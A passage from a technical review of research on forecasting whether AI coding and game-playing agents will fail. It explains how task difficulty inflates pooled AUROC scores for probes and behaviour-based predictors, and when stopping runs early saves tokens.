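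Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, labelled individual steps instead of whole runs. They trained Llama-2-7B, an older language model, to act in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text game based on school science experiments. At each step they sampled several continuations and averaged the final rewards. They labelled the step a success if the average was clearly high, a failure if it was clearly low, and gave it no label if it was in between. Linear probes then predicted the labels:

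| Test | Accuracy across steps and layers |
|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 83–100% |
| ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 50–100% |
| ALFWorld | 60–95% |

These figures probably come from very few examples. Every ALFWorld accuracy is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 test examples at each step. With 20 examples, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The ScienceWorld rows may also be swapped. The paper reports an accuracy of 100% and an F1 score of 0.67 for one probe, which is impossible, and the numbers are consistent only if the labels of two tables were swapped.

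Kaur and colleagues also tried steering the agent in the "success" direction at the third step. This raised accuracy by 1.1%, less than the 2.8% they got by sampling several attempts and keeping the best.

Researchers have also built failure detectors for robots. Ruan and colleagues cite FIPER, a 2025 system that calibrates alarms for a robot's policy while it runs. All of these forecasts may only track how easy the task is, like the short-corridor neuron in the first section that looks like a success detector.

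### An easy task and a hard task

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two real bugs in Django, a popular tool for building websites. An agent tried to fix each bug ten times. It fixed one nine times and the other only once. A score based only on the task's failure rate would be 0.1 for every attempt at the easy bug and 0.9 for every attempt at the hard one.

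The AUROC compares every failed run with every successful run. There are ten of each, which makes 100 pairs. A pair is right if the failed run has the higher score, and a tie counts as half:

| | 9 successes on the easy bug | 1 success on the hard bug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure on the easy bug | 9 ties | 1 wrong |
| 9 failures on the hard bug | 81 right | 9 ties |

The AUROC is (81 + 18/2)/100 = 0.900 because the score predicts which bug is harder. But all ten attempts at the same bug have the same score, so it can't predict which of them will fail. Every comparison within a task is a tie, and the within-task AUROC is 0.500.

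Any pooled AUROC splits into two parts:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task. To calculate it, multiply the successes by the failures for each task, add up the results, and divide by all the successes times all the failures. For the two bugs, w is (9 × 1 + 1 × 9)/(10 × 10) = 0.18. The cross-task AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988, and the formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. (If a collection contains runs by several models, each model's attempts at a task count separately.)

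With more tasks, w, the share of pairs that come from the same task, becomes very small. In one collection of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, it was 0.00068. Getting every same-task pair right, instead of half of them, would raise the pooled AUROC by only 0.0003 if the other pairs stayed the same. A probe that detected failing runs would also get more of the cross-task pairs right, so a high pooled AUROC could come from a real signal or just from a good guess about difficulty.

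Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured both kinds of AUROC on about 80,000 coding runs by three Llama 3 models:

| Score based on | Pooled | Within task |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate for that task and model | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Agent's behaviour in its first 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| Agent's behaviour in its first 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

By the usual pooled measure, the score that ignores the run looks far better than the ones that use it.

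### Hidden states within a task

An agent's hidden states may contain information about its chances of success that doesn't appear in its behaviour. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used recorded runs by two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, which had each attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times. They ran the recorded text through the models again and extracted the hidden states at four layers after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. They trained linear probes on these states to predict failure and tested them on new tasks.

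Within tasks, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. After correction for the number of tests, one combination of layer and turn remained significant for Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.551, and none did for Laguna. The method seems sound, because the probe scored 1.000 when the researchers added a feature that revealed the outcome and stayed near 0.5 with random noise or shuffled labels.

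Probes could easily predict other things from the same hidden states, such as the length of the run (r² up to 0.98) and the software project the task came from (AUROC up to 1.00). Length was a good predictor of failure when tasks were pooled. For Laguna, a baseline that used only the number of tokens and turns so far beat the best hidden-state probe at every checkpoint, by 0.029 to 0.093 in pooled AUROC. Within tasks, the baseline scored 0.502 to 0.503, which is about chance. This resembles the delivery robot's step count, except that length here seems to indicate the kind of task.

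Bulut had found the same pattern in a reasoning model, using public data with 256 attempts at each of 128 maths problems. After four tokens, a hidden-state probe had a pooled AUROC of 0.849, close to the 0.84 of the published probe it was modelled on. Only 22 of the problems had enough successes and failures to compare, and within those its AUROC was 0.496. Bulut also scored each of 192,315 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by how often the other attempts at the same problem were right. These scores had an AUROC of 0.873, as good as many published probes, without using anything from the answer being scored.

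These probes were trained on all the runs together, so they may have mostly learned about difficulty, which separates most of the pairs, and missed a weaker signal about the attempt. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average hidden state and trained another probe on what was left. It still did no better than chance after four tokens, but scored 0.556 after 32. Analyzed separately, only three of the 22 problems showed a strong signal. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, because the model had answered without working the problem out.

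Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tried something similar with the Llama agents' visible behaviour. They trained a predictor on pairs of runs from the same task, and it reached a within-task AUROC of 0.547 after five turns. But they trained their hidden-state probes on all the runs together, so a probe trained on differences within a task might still predict outcomes better.

The hidden-state result is also limited to two open models, coding tasks and the first ten turns. To save memory, the analysis excluded Laguna's runs of more than 16,000 tokens, which may have included some of the clearest failures. For Laguna, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a within-task AUROC of 0.554 or more. A strong early signal that a linear probe could read is therefore unlikely, but a weak one, such as an AUROC of 0.53, is quite possible.

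### Why some probes do better

The probes for failed actions don't conflict with these results, because they detect failures that have already happened rather than forecast them. The screen already shows that the switch is off. The inputs are also matched, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the probes' success.

Forecasts get better as a run goes on. Among the Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC for visible behaviour rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. The same runs were measured throughout, so short runs dropping out can't explain the rise. For the 500 coding tasks, behaviour over the whole run reached 0.656. This may help to explain the results of Ruan and colleagues. More than a third of their runs ended within two rounds, so the "first action" of a crafting task can be a much larger part of the run than the first turn of a coding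 task usually is.

In WebShop, the AUROC rose from 0.591 to 0.896 in three rounds. This rise is also hard to explain by difficulty alone, since the task doesn't change between rounds. The probe could have become better at detecting difficulty, but part of the rise seems more likely to have come from what the agent had done. Comparing attempts at the same task would settle this.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared 17 models on everyday assistant tasks and found that failures were harder to predict in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.66. The within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and only 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differ in many ways besides capability, so this is only an association. Still, a probe that works on the models Ruan and colleagues used, which have 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, may not work on a much stronger agent.

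### When stopping a run pays off

A monitor has to be quite accurate before it is worth stopping runs. To see why, suppose that its scores for successful and failed attempts at a task follow two bell curves of equal width, and that we set the threshold so that it wrongly stops 10% of the successful attempts. It would then catch this share of the failures:

| Within-task AUROC | Failures caught |
|---|---|
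| 0.55 | 13% |
| 0.84 | 55% |
| 0.93 | 79% |

At 0.55, the monitor is only slightly better than stopping 10% of all attempts at random.

To estimate how accurate a monitor would need to be, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed Laguna's recorded runs under a fixed token limit. Each time a policy chose a task, the replay drew one of the recorded attempts at it and deducted the tokens it had used. The aim was to solve as many different tasks as possible. The baseline policy started with tasks that another model had often solved with few tokens, and adjusted its choices as results came in. They then added simulated monitors of different accuracy that could stop a run after five turns.

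Stopping runs helped only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or 0.93 with 5 million. If the monitor made more of its mistakes on hard tasks, it needed an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00. The early monitors that were tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55. With a real monitor added, the policy solved between 0.6 and 4.2 fewer tasks on average, a difference small enough to be chance.

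Information about difficulty was much more useful. With 2 million tokens, the policy that chose which tasks to attempt solved 162 of Qwen's 500 tasks, while the policy that worked through them in turn solved 53. A probe that detects only difficulty could therefore still help someone choose tasks, though records of past attempts may provide the same information with less work.

This also explains how Ruan and colleagues could save 60% of their tokens. Their baseline let every run finish, so a monitor that stops all attempts at hopeless tasks will save many tokens. They did not test whether choosing better tasks beforehand would have saved as much.

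The range from 0.84 to 0.93 depends on the tasks, the budget and the alternative, so it is not a general standard. In a replay of another model's coding runs, even a perfect monitor didn't help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens and became useful only at 25 million. With a small budget, a policy that already picks the easiest tasks probably has few failing runs left to stop.
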